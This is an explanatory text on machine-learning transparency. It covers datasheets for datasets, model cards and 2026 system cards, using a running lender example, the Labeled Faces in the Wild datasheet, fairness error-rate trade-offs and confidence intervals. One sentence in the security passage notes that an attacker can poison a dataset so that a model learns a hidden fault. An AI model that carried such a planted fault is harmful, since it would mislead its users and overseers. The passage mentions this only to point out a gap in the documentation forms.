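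Ordinary networks may also be less opaque than most researchers assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Someone who knew what nearly every neuron does would still have to work out how huge numbers of them combine to produce a single answer.

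## What does a datasheet record about a dataset?

A datasheet is a document in which the creators of a dataset answer a standard list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they gathered it and what people should use it for. For a lender's scoring card, a datasheet records whose loans the points came from, which readers could not learn from the published points alone. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the idea in a draft posted in March 2018, when machine learning had no standard way of documenting data and many datasets came with little or no description.

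### The analogy with electronic components

The name "datasheet" comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish one for every component. A capacitor's datasheet lists its dimensions, the temperatures at which it works and how far its capacitance may stray from the stated value. It may also include a graph of how the capacitance changes over 1,000 hours. An engineer can use this information to tell whether the capacitor suits a particular circuit. Datasets are components too, since developers use them to build models, whose purposes may be very different from what the datasets' creators had in mind.

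Datasets differ from hardware parts in several ways, some of which Gebru and colleagues point out. Developers regularly train models on data whose limits they do not know, whereas a hardware builder would not buy a part without a datasheet. A manufacturer that fails to rule out a dangerous use of its part may also have to pay for the damage. Harm from a model is hard to trace back to a dataset, so the dataset's creators have less reason to be careful.

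The biggest difference between datasheets for electronic components and those for datasets is measurement. In 2018 the International Electrotechnical Commission had about 9,000 standards in force, including more than ten for resistors, so a buyer can repeat a manufacturer's test and compare the results. Datasheets for datasets consist mostly of prose because there is no equivalent test for properties such as representativeness. Whether a set of loan records is representative, for example, depends on who will apply for the loans.

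### The seven groups of questions

The final version of the form, from 2021, has about 50 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. The table shows one question from each group, some of them shortened, with an honest answer the lender might give about its 50,000 loan records.

| Group | Question | The lender's answer | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose was the dataset created? | To keep track of unpaid debts | The records may lack facts that would help predict repayment |
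| Composition | Is it a sample, and if so, is it representative? | It covers only people who received a loan | The error rate may be wrong for applicants in general |
| Collection | Was each fact observed, reported or inferred, and did anyone verify it? | We counted a loan as repaid if the borrower missed no payment in the first year | Later defaults count as repayments |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Was any of this done? | We deleted every record with a blank entry | People with no credit cards have no debt ratio, so they have disappeared from the data |
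| Uses | Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used? | Mortgages, because all the loans were small | A bank may be about to use the model on loans unlike any in the data |
| Distribution | Do third parties restrict the data? | The credit bureau forbids resale | A buyer may have no right to the records |
| Maintenance | Will the dataset be updated? | No, and the newest loan dates from 2021 | The records predate a rise in interest rates |

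Some questions apply only if the data relates to people, which for Gebru and colleagues includes any text that a person wrote. The creators must state whether they notified these people, whether the people consented, and whether they can withdraw consent. A lender, for example, might have to disclose that its borrowers agreed to a credit check but were never told about a model. In the motivation group of questions, the creators must also state who paid for the dataset, which could reveal that a funder had an interest in the results.

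Gebru and colleagues tried the form on two well-known datasets that other people had made. One was a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University had assembled for training models to tell praise from criticism. According to the preprocessing answers, Pang and Lee kept only reviews with clear ratings. On a five-star scale, they counted four stars or more as positive and two or fewer as negative, and discarded the rest. A company that wants to train a model on these reviews to sort customer feedback can learn from this that the dataset contains no lukewarm ones.

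### The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

The other dataset was Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. They designed it for one task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Gebru and colleagues compiled its datasheet from published sources.

#### Who is in the images

The dataset has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear more than once. (A summary table in the datasheet gives 5,649 people, which must be an error, because the same table lists 1,680 people with several images and 4,069 with one, and these add up to 5,749.) Of the people, 77.5% are male, and 83.5% are White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. Only 1.57% are aged 20 or under.

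The creators did not have these percentages when they released the dataset. Researchers at Michigan State University published them in 2014, after paying three crowd workers per image to judge the age, gender and race of the person shown. The datasheet's text describes the percentages as a distribution of images, but its table labels them as shares of people, so it is unclear which they count. The two could differ, because some people appear in many more images than others.

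#### How the creators gathered them

Software collected photographs and captions from news articles on the web. The Viola-Jones detector then searched the photographs for faces. A human operator removed false detections and took each person's name from the caption.

Every step in building the dataset affected what it contains. It can only include people whom the news covered. The detector found few faces in profile or from above or below, and Gebru and colleagues warn that it may also have missed people of some races, genders or ages more than others. If a caption was wrong, the face was given the wrong name. The dataset's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, lists seven wrongly labelled pairs in the main test set, although the accompanying text still says there are six. The creators leave the errors in place so that new results can be compared with old ones.

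#### Consent

The people in the photographs did not consent. The datasheet's stated reason is that the pictures were already public. It answers "Unknown" to whether they were notified, although a later answer states that nobody explicitly informed them that their images were going into a dataset. It also answers "Unknown" to whether an ethics board reviewed the project. Gebru and colleagues did not create the dataset, so this could mean either that no review took place or that they found no record of one.

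Some of the other answers don't address the question. One question is whether anything about the dataset's composition could lead to unfair treatment of a group. The answer given is that the risk of harm is minimal because the data was already public, which addresses privacy but not the fact that more than three quarters of the people are men. Another question is whether the data reveals sensitive facts such as racial origin, and the answer is that nothing in it is confidential. Even the people who designed the form gave weak answers to good questions. They did better at the end, where they list the dataset's likely biases and advise against using it for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

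#### What a buyer could infer

Suppose a school wants cameras that recognise its pupils at the door, and a vendor offers a model that scored 99% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The dataset's datasheet shows that this score is poor evidence for the school. The test contained hardly any children and few faces seen from above, the angle of a camera over a door. The model also had to compare two photographs, while the school needs it to pick one pupil out of hundreds. The creators warn on their website that results on the first task are a poor guide to the second. They add that the dataset is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and that they did not intend it for vetting commercial products.

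The school cannot work out how often the model would fail on its pupils. If 1.57% of the test pairs showed someone aged 20 or under, a model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score 98.4%. But the model might also be excellent with children, because the vendor may have trained it on millions of other photographs. To find out, the school needs test results for children. It would also need a datasheet for those other photographs to know whether the people in them had agreed to their use.

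### Why the form has no tick boxes

The final text of *Datasheets for Datasets* describes about two years of revision, during which the researchers tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The 2018 draft put legal and ethical questions in a separate group at the end. Product teams were more likely to answer these questions when they came up alongside the relevant stage of the work, so the researchers moved them into the sections for those stages. Questions about consent are now in the collection section, and questions about how long creators may keep personal data are in the maintenance section.

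Lawyers prompted another change. The draft had asked whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Most dataset creators cannot judge that, but they know whether they notified people and what the notice said, so the final form asks for facts like these instead.

The researchers also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, so most questions that could be answered with one word now also ask for a description. If the lender could just tick a box to confirm that it had cleaned its data, nobody would learn that it had deleted the records of everyone without a credit card.

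In the final version of their paper, Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the creation of datasheets because they want creators to think about their choices. An earlier draft had suggested an interactive survey that would turn creators' answers into a datasheet automatically. They recommend reading the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data, while the plan can still change. For example, a lender that reads the question about representativeness at this stage might approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, to find out how many repay.

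In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue that open-ended answers describe a dataset without measuring its quality, and that conference reviewers, who face a surge of submissions, cannot compare one description with another. In 2022 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring dataset descriptions to follow machine-readable standards, and in 2025 it prescribed a particular one, Croissant. Winata and colleagues object that these are still only descriptions. They want more automation, and propose that a person or a language model score datasets on ten aspects of quality, such as the source of the data and the checks on its labels. They also assert that people who use datasets seldom consult datasheets, though an experiment with 23 engineers suggests that a datasheet can help those who do.

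The two proposals serve different people. A score would help a reviewer with 20 papers to read, but it would not make the lender reconsider whom to include. Winata and colleagues applied their scoring to published papers, so a dataset could score well because its paper describes it well. Appel (2025) takes a middle position in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, preferring interactive tools that guide a person through the form because fully automated documents often contain errors. Appel still considers a poor automated document better than none.

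### What the form cannot do

Gebru and colleagues accept that creators cannot foresee every use of their data. They also point out that finding a bias often requires labels that the creators do not have. A lender that never recorded its borrowers' ethnicity cannot report whether one ethnic group is missing from its records, and collecting that information would raise privacy problems. A datasheet suits a dataset that rarely changes better than one that changes every day. Filling it in takes time, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 draft that an honest answer could expose an organisation to lawsuits or bad publicity, or reveal a trade secret.

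The answers in a datasheet are also only the creators' statements, which a reader without the data usually cannot check. The miscount of faces was discovered only because the same table contained the figures needed to correct it. If the lender wrongly wrote that its sample was representative of all applicants, nothing in the datasheet would reveal the mistake.

Appel notes that the questions do not cover security. An attacker can poison a dataset by adding examples that teach the model a hidden fault, and a creator could complete the whole form without mentioning who was able to alter the records. Appel also reports that practitioners do not regularly use the existing forms.

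### Data statements, nutrition labels and Data Cards

Several other forms record some of the same information. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language datasets, which emphasise who wrote the text and who labelled it. If people from one region label comments as rude or polite, a model trained on their labels may treat another region's ordinary speech as rude. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions to the datasheet of any language dataset. Winata and colleagues found that recent papers still report little about labellers' backgrounds.

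The dataset nutrition label is modeled on the panel on a food packet and gives a quick, standard summary. It is easier to scan than a datasheet but has less room for explanation. Its developers have since adopted some of the datasheet's questions.

Google's Data Cards are also summaries, meant to accompany longer documents such as datasheets. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe writing 22 of them with 12 teams and creating a template that covers 31 topics. Each row of a card becomes more detailed from left to right, so a reader in a hurry can stop early. The researchers chose this layout after people complained that transparency documents were themselves opaque. When the researchers asked 30 experts at the company for examples of documentation, the experts quickly gave bad ones but could not name an exemplary one.

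Pushkarna and colleagues also offer some support for the idea that writing documentation makes creators think. Preparing a card led one team to ask why so many of its values were unknown. The anecdote comes from the cards' designers, but it describes the effect that Gebru and colleagues had hoped for. Gebru and colleagues also thought that a datasheet might help people affected by a model, such as a refused loan applicant. Pushkarna and colleagues instead restrict Data Cards to readers with access to technical expertise, and recommend separate documents for everyone else.

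### Web-scale training sets

Unlike the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, the training data for a large language model is too large for anyone to examine in full. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the size of this data as between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages.

Researchers can complete a datasheet even for a very large dataset. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) includes one for 1.357 billion news articles from Common Crawl. Researchers can use software to answer many of the questions about composition. The datasheet reports that 41.9% of the web domains have no known country, and that the country labels were right 88.8% of the time in a check of 225 sites. It also includes a warning that the researchers kept duplicate articles, so a story that many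 papers reprinted will count many times. It does not mention that the archive is biased towards news outlets that publish machine-readable feeds, although the paper mentions this elsewhere.

Lazzaroni and colleagues gave much less information in response to the questions about people. Under notification they wrote "Not applicable", because Common Crawl had collected the data, and under ethical review "N/A". They said the dataset held no confidential data because all of it came from public websites. Their datasheet contains no answer about consent. These replies are defensible for researchers who only processed an existing archive, but if everyone who reuses the archive answers the same way, nobody has to account for the people in it.

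*RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a dataset of German academic websites, takes a stricter view. It states that neither a page's being public nor a crawler's obeying the site's instructions establishes that the writer consented. The dataset therefore includes web addresses and descriptions but not the text itself. Without the text, it depends on pages that can change or vanish, so two people who download it a year apart may get different data. The form covers this problem with a question about external resources.

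An honest answer in a datasheet can also be too vague to act on. DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, and its curators warned in the datasheet that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the collection in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimated that it included at least 136,000 images of people's résumés, and that the curators' face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. The warning was correct, but developers could not learn from it how much personal data the collection contained, or what kind. The audit shows that creators could estimate such quantities without looking at every image.

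Hong and colleagues also describe LAION-5B, an earlier collection of the same type, whose creators advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying the resulting models' behaviour and biases. Developers nevertheless trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of it, and millions of people now use these image generators. CommonPool's curators intended their collection for academic research, but released its table of links and captions under a licence that permits commercial use.

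Developers increasingly assemble training data from existing datasets, so its documentation becomes a set of references to other documents. *MixtureVitae* (2025) lists its sources by name, including synthetic text that a model produced by rewording web pages from two other datasets. *NeoMME* (2026), which describes a model that processes text and images, lists the 58 datasets in the model's text mixture, each with a link to its documentation and a weight for how often the developers sampled from it. The developers caution that these weights are settings and may not match the share of text that the model actually saw. To find out whether the writers of that text consented, a reader would have to check the documentation for all 58 datasets, any of which may give the answer as "Not applicable".

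## What does a model card report about a model?

A model card is a short report that developers publish with a trained model. It gives the model's purpose, its test results, how those results differ between groups of people, and the uses to avoid. The school choosing face-recognition cameras needed test results for children, which the vendor would give in a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. The group included Timnit Gebru, the lead author of the datasheets proposal, and most of its members worked at Google. They wanted the card to be one or two pages long and to complement a datasheet.

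Researchers had already found commercial models that worked worse for some groups, but only after the models were in use and people had complained. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results by group when they release a model, and pointed to other industries that had been late to do this. Crash testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men had led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results by age, race and gender.

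### The nine sections

Suppose the lender introduces a larger, riskier loan and trains a new model for it. The table lists the nine sections of a model card and what the lender might write in each.

| Section | What the developer reports | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address | Logistic regression, version 1 |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Personal loans, not mortgages |
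| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Ethnic group, sex and age, but we have no results by age |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision threshold and method for estimating uncertainty | Four error rates, with approval at a repayment probability of 80% or more |
| Evaluation data | The test data, and why the developer chose it | 900 past borrowers who told us their ethnic group |
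| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise a minimum | Past loans, mostly to group A |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | The model refuses 10% of good borrowers in group A and 25% in group B |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | People we wrongly refuse may turn to costlier lenders |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | We tested too few women in group B |

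A model card includes much less about training data than a datasheet does. Mitchell and colleagues would like as much detail about the training data as about the test data, but they accept that this information may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement. In that case they ask only for the basic distribution of groups in the data and anything else that would help a reader guess what biases the model has learned. The lender could meet this minimum with one line giving the share of its past borrowers in each ethnic group. A reader would not learn that the lender had removed everyone without a credit card from the data, or that it had counted some later defaults as repayments.

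Model cards are also meant for a wider range of readers than Google's Data Cards. Mitchell and colleagues list policymakers, companies choosing a model, and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy. The applicant refused by the lender could cite the 25% figure in a complaint if she knew the card existed and understood the figure.

### Choosing what to compare

Under "factors", developers list whatever might make the model work better in some cases than in others. Mitchell and colleagues divide them into instruments, environments and groups of people. A face detector's accuracy may depend on the camera's lens and software, and it is often lower in dim light or humid air. For the lender, an instrument might be the credit bureau that supplies the file, and an environment might be a recession.

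The developer has to list the factors likely to matter, then the factors it tested, and explain any difference. This is one of the most useful parts of the form because readers can see which results are missing. The lender's entry lists age as likely to matter but gives no results by age, so a bank with many young customers knows to ask for them.

Comparing groups requires labels for who belongs to each one. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions. If neither is available, they suggest using public figures whose identities are publicly known. They also acknowledge that it is not always clear whether a dataset should label race or gender at all.

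Mitchell and colleagues also want model cards to report results for intersectional groups, people who share two or more characteristics. They take the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women accused the company of discriminating against them in hiring. The judges rejected the claim, noting that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But all the secretaries were White women and all the Black factory workers were men, so the company had no jobs for Black women. Separate hiring figures for women and for Black people could not show this.

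### Four error rates

The lender tests its new model on 800 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B. All of them received loans, so "approved" and "refused" in this table show what the new model would have decided.

| What happened, and what the model would have done | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, approved | 540 | 45 |
| Repaid, refused | 60 | 15 |
| Defaulted, approved | 60 | 5 |
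| Defaulted, refused | 140 | 35 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. If "positive" means a prediction that someone will repay, the four rows are true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). Mitchell and colleagues list four error rates that developers can calculate from them:

| Rate | Formula | Meaning for the lender | Group A | Group B |
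|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of people who repaid whom the model would refuse | 60/600 = 10% | 15/60 = 25% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of defaulters whom it would approve | 60/200 = 30% | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of approvals that end in default | 60/600 = 10% | 5/50 = 10% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of refusals that turn away someone who would repay | 60/200 = 30% | 15/50 = 30% |

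Across both groups, the model refuses 75 of the 660 people who repaid, or 11.4%. This is close to group A's rate because 600 of the 660 are in group A. A disaggregated evaluation reports the rates separately, 10% for group A and 25% for group B, and shows that people who repaid in group B are two and a half times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

Different people care about different rates. An applicant who would repay wants a low false negative rate, while the lender's investors want a low false discovery rate, because defaults cost them money. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance cameras, whose operators want to minimize missed targets, while the people being watched want to minimize false alarms. They recommend that developers report all four rates and explain which they prioritized and why.

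The rates also depend on the decision threshold. If the lender raised its threshold from 80% to 90%, it would approve fewer defaulters and refuse more people who would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask developers to justify the threshold. They suggest that digital cards include a slider so readers can change the threshold and see how the results change. Other researchers have since built interactive model cards.

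Some models produce a score and leave the decision to the user. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of these scores across groups, including the average and the spread. For systems with no yes-or-no output, a developer could similarly compare the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong for speakers of different ages, or the quality of translations for different groups.

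### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Several definitions of fairness require one or more of these rates to be the same for every group. Equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates, so that people who would repay the lender have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well, and the lender's model meets neither definition.

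But the lender could reply that its model treats the two groups identically. In each group, 90% of the people it approves repay. This share is the positive predictive value, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. Refusals are equally reliable, since 30% of the people the model refuses in each group would have repaid.

The two sets of rates conflict because the groups have different base rates. In group A 75% of borrowers repaid, and in group B 60% did. For a group with base rate p, the definitions of the error rates give this formula:

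FDR / (1 − FDR) = (1 − p) / p × FPR / (1 − FNR)

The left side is the number of defaulters per repayer among the people approved. The right side is the same ratio for the whole group, multiplied by the share of defaulters the model approves divided by the share of repayers it approves. This is 0.25/0.75 × 0.30/0.90 for group A and 0.40/0.60 × 0.125/0.75 for group B. Both come to 1/9, or one defaulter for every nine repayers.

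If the lender changed the model until group B had the same false negative and false positive rates as group A, it would approve 54 of the 60 repayers in group B, nine more than before, and 12 of the 40 defaulters. Of the 66 people approved, 18% would default, compared with 10% in group A. The last fraction in the formula would be the same for both groups but the first would still differ, so the false discovery rates would have to differ too. All three error rates can match only if the groups have equal base rates, the model never approves a defaulter, or the model is useless because it approves no repayers.

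Alexandra Chouldechova published an equivalent formula in 2017 in a study of reoffending scores. By then the conflict had caused a public dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected that the score wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk much more often than White ones. The vendor answered that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rearrest rates.

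A model card cannot settle which rate ought to be equal. But a lender could present the model as fair by publishing only its false discovery rates, and that is harder when the card includes all four rates. The source of the base rates also matters. If the lender used to charge group B higher interest, that interest may have caused some of those defaults.

### How certain are the results for small groups?

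The lender tested only 60 people in group B who repaid, so the 25% might partly reflect chance. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to give confidence intervals where they can. For a rate r measured on n people, an approximate 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

The interval runs from 7.6% to 12.4% for group A and from 14% to 36% for group B. The same method puts the difference between the groups at about 4 to 26 percentage points. The lender can be fairly confident that its model refuses good borrowers more often in group B, but does not know whether the problem is small or severe.

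Results for intersectional groups are much less certain. Suppose 12 of the 60 people in group B who repaid were women, and the model would refuse 4 of them, or 33%, compared with 11 of the 48 men, or 23%. One more refusal would raise the women's rate to 42%. The simple formula is unreliable for so few people, but the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 14% to 61%. The model may therefore treat these women slightly better than the men in group B, or it may refuse most of the women who would repay.

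To measure a rate of about 33% to within 5 points, the lender would need roughly 340 women in group B who had repaid. Only 12 of its 900 test records belong to such women, so it would need about 25,000 records chosen in the same way, or a special effort to find more women in group B. The number of groups also grows quickly as traits are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, and 660 repayers spread evenly among them would leave about 16 in each. If each combination had a 95% confidence interval, on average about two of the 40 intervals would miss the true rate by chance.

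A card that leaves out small groups would hide the kind of cases at issue in DeGraffenreid's lawsuit, and a card that gives 33% without an interval would make the lender's estimate look more precise than it is. The most useful entry gives the rate, the number of people and the interval, and states that the test is inconclusive.

### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. One describes a neural network that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The network's intended uses include finding happy moments in a photo collection and describing pictures to blind people. The card rules out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only how faces looked.

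The card gives all four error rates for women and men, for younger and older people, and for the four combinations. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrap resampling, drawing many new samples from the test results to see how much the rates vary. Men had a higher false negative rate than women, so the model missed a larger share of their smiles. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so a "smiling" label on an older man was more likely to be wrong.

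Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training on more pictures of older men might help. But the false discovery rate also depends on how often a group smiles. Suppose that, for every group, the model misses 10% of smiles and wrongly detects a smile on 8% of unsmiling faces. Then 8% of "smiling" labels would be wrong in a group that smiles in half its photographs, and 15% would be wrong in a group that smiles in a third of them. To tell which explanation applies, a reader has to compare the groups' false positive rates, which are also on the card.

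These rates are easy to confuse, and the card's definitions of the false discovery and false omission rates are muddled. Its advice is also questionable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the model for finding "fun moments", but an app that missed more of men's smiles would include men in fewer of the moments it picked.

The card has no results by race or skin type, although the Gender Shades audit had recently found that commercial face software had high error rates on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues list both as relevant factors and explain that no public dataset of smiles had those labels. They recommend a test set labelled by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale used by dermatologists. A developer reading the card would learn that nobody had tested whether the model made more errors on darker-skinned women, but could not tell from the card whether it did.

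The training and test photographs also come from the same collection of celebrity pictures, CelebA. Celebrities often pose for professional photographers, so the error rates may be higher on ordinary snapshots. Mitchell and colleagues chose the collection only to demonstrate the form. For real use, they recommend test data that covers both typical and difficult cases. For example, a company whose staff are much alike could test a model on people like them, and separately on outsiders, such as children and older people.

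### The toxicity classifier

The other card describes a model that Jigsaw, a Google company, developed in 2017 to score how likely people are to find an online comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away from a discussion. Jigsaw meant the model to help human moderators, and the card rules out fully automatic moderation. The training data was proprietary, so the card describes it only briefly, as comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* that paid workers had labelled.

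Some groups attract far more abuse than others in real comments, so a model trained on these comments may treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. The researchers tested for this with artificial sentences in which only the identity term changed. A template such as "I am a proud ___ person" is harmless with any identity term in the gap, so a high score for "gay" is a fault in the model.

The card measures performance by pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ordinary AUC can miss a bias against a whole group. Suppose a harmless comment containing "gay" scores 0.6 and a toxic one 0.9, while a harmless comment about another group scores 0.2 and a toxic one 0.5. The toxic comment containing "gay" scores higher than the harmless one, so the ordinary AUC for that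 group is 1. Pinned AUC mixes in the comments about other groups. The harmless comment at 0.6 then ranks above the toxic one at 0.5, which lowers the pinned AUC.

Version 1 of the model did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Jigsaw's team then worked to reduce the bias, and version 5 performed much more evenly across terms. The card shows the results for both versions side by side. Developers need to write a new card for each release because the results for one version can mislead a website operator who is using or considering another.

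Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine model cards might have helped the team find the bias earlier. That is plausible, but users had already noticed the problem, and the researchers chose a test designed to detect it. A card written in 2017 would have revealed the bias only if someone had thought to test identity terms. The published card covers only comments that mention a group. It does not break down results by who wrote the comment, so readers cannot use it to check whether the model misjudges a particular dialect. Pinned AUC also does not measure how many harmless comments a website would flag at its chosen threshold.

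Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental, and also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing. Later audits found that many published cards were incomplete.

### From model cards to system cards

AI companies adopted model cards and gradually changed what they covered. OpenAI published a short model card with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic called its 2023 report on Claude 2 a model card, and by 2025 it was publishing system cards. The new name reflects that users deal with a model combined with instructions, filters and other safeguards, which can change the results considerably.

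Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a product's behavior can depend on things other than the model's weights. The two products use identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. With the instructions Anthropic uses in its own app, it did so in 94%. A card for the weights alone would have reported only the 60% figure, which doesn't reflect what most of the app's users would experience.

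In *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024) proposed replacing a model card's "ethical considerations" section with one on trustworthiness and another on risk management. They based the trustworthiness section on guidelines from a European Commission expert group, the OECD and the American standards agency NIST. Fairness is one of nine characteristics these guidelines share; others include safety, security and privacy. They also noted a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

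The AI companies' cards have moved much further towards risk management. Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long. The first tests it reports check whether the model could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Later chapters cover hacking, the model's honesty, its possible welfare and its skill at tasks such as programming. Anthropic's policy commits it to testing for catastrophic risks and publishing what it finds, which helps explain why those tests come first.

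### What two system cards from 2026 report about groups

Anthropic's section on bias and integrity is about seven pages long. Its main test of bias against groups is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers attributes such as age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. One item describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Another version includes the fact that the 22-year-old could not remember people's names, so the model should name the younger person even though that contradicts the stereotype.

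Mythos 5.1 answered essentially all of the ambiguous questions correctly. On the questions with enough information, it was right 89.9% of the time, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5. Its bias score on these questions was −0.91%, where zero means that its errors lean neither towards nor away from stereotypes. In BBQ's published formula, the score is twice the share of stereotyped answers among all answers that name a person, minus 1. By that formula, a score of −0.91% would mean that 49.5% of those answers matched a stereotype. Anthropic attributes the slightly negative score to the model answering "cannot be determined" more often when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype.

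These are good results, but Anthropic gives only totals, with no confidence intervals and no breakdown by age, race or any other attribute in the benchmark. A bias of +5% on questions about age and −5% on an equal number of questions about disability would average to zero, just as the lender's overall refusal rate of 11.4% hid the gap between groups A and B. Anthropic also gives no intersectional results, which could expose a gap between, say, older women and older men.

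BBQ also differs from the error rates on a model card because it tests how a model describes fictional people. The lender's 25% measures how often real people in group B would be refused a loan they could repay. A model could avoid every stereotype in BBQ and still give worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect.

The same section includes a test of political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. The test covers political positions, not demographic groups, and another Claude model graded the responses. Elsewhere, Anthropic states that the quality of Claude's output varies by language and reports two multilingual benchmarks. But the card's tables of single-message tests on child safety and self-harm combine all the languages tested into one figure.

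OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes results for one demographic group, users under 18. OpenAI tested whether the model followed stricter rules for teenagers in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI built the tests from unusually difficult conversations, so the scores do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. They also do not show whether teenagers get less accurate answers than adults. The headings OpenAI lists for the chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability do not mention bias or fairness.

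Neither company meets the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues set for training data. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. OpenAI mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. Neither company's training data section gives figures for the distribution of groups. Both companies released newer models in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's new card and found no meaningful change in its summary of the training.

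OpenAI follows the advice to keep a card up to date. Its change log for GPT-6 Astra lists revisions on three dates in September, including corrections to the original card's health scores after OpenAI found that it had set up the tests wrongly.

These cards have no table like the lender's, for good reason. That format suits a model with one task and known right answers, but a general-purpose model does many tasks, such as writing code and summarising medical notes, so it has no single false negative rate. Companies could still choose a few important tasks and report results by group. They could ask a model the same medical question in several dialects, or submit the same job application under different names. Neither company's system card gives the four rates for loan decisions, so a lender that wanted to use Claude or GPT-6 Astra to assess applications would have to run the model on its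 own past loans and calculate the rates for each group.

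## Which faults can each kind of transparency reveal?

A lender that tests a model on its own past loans can find a high error rate but not the cause. The model may give weight to the wrong fact, the records may leave people out, or the label may measure something other than repayment. Five well-known failures, four of them in medicine, help show which of these faults a readable rule, a datasheet or a model card would expose. Developers built most of these models before datasheets and model cards existed, so what a complete and honest document would have contained is partly a matter of judgement.

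### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

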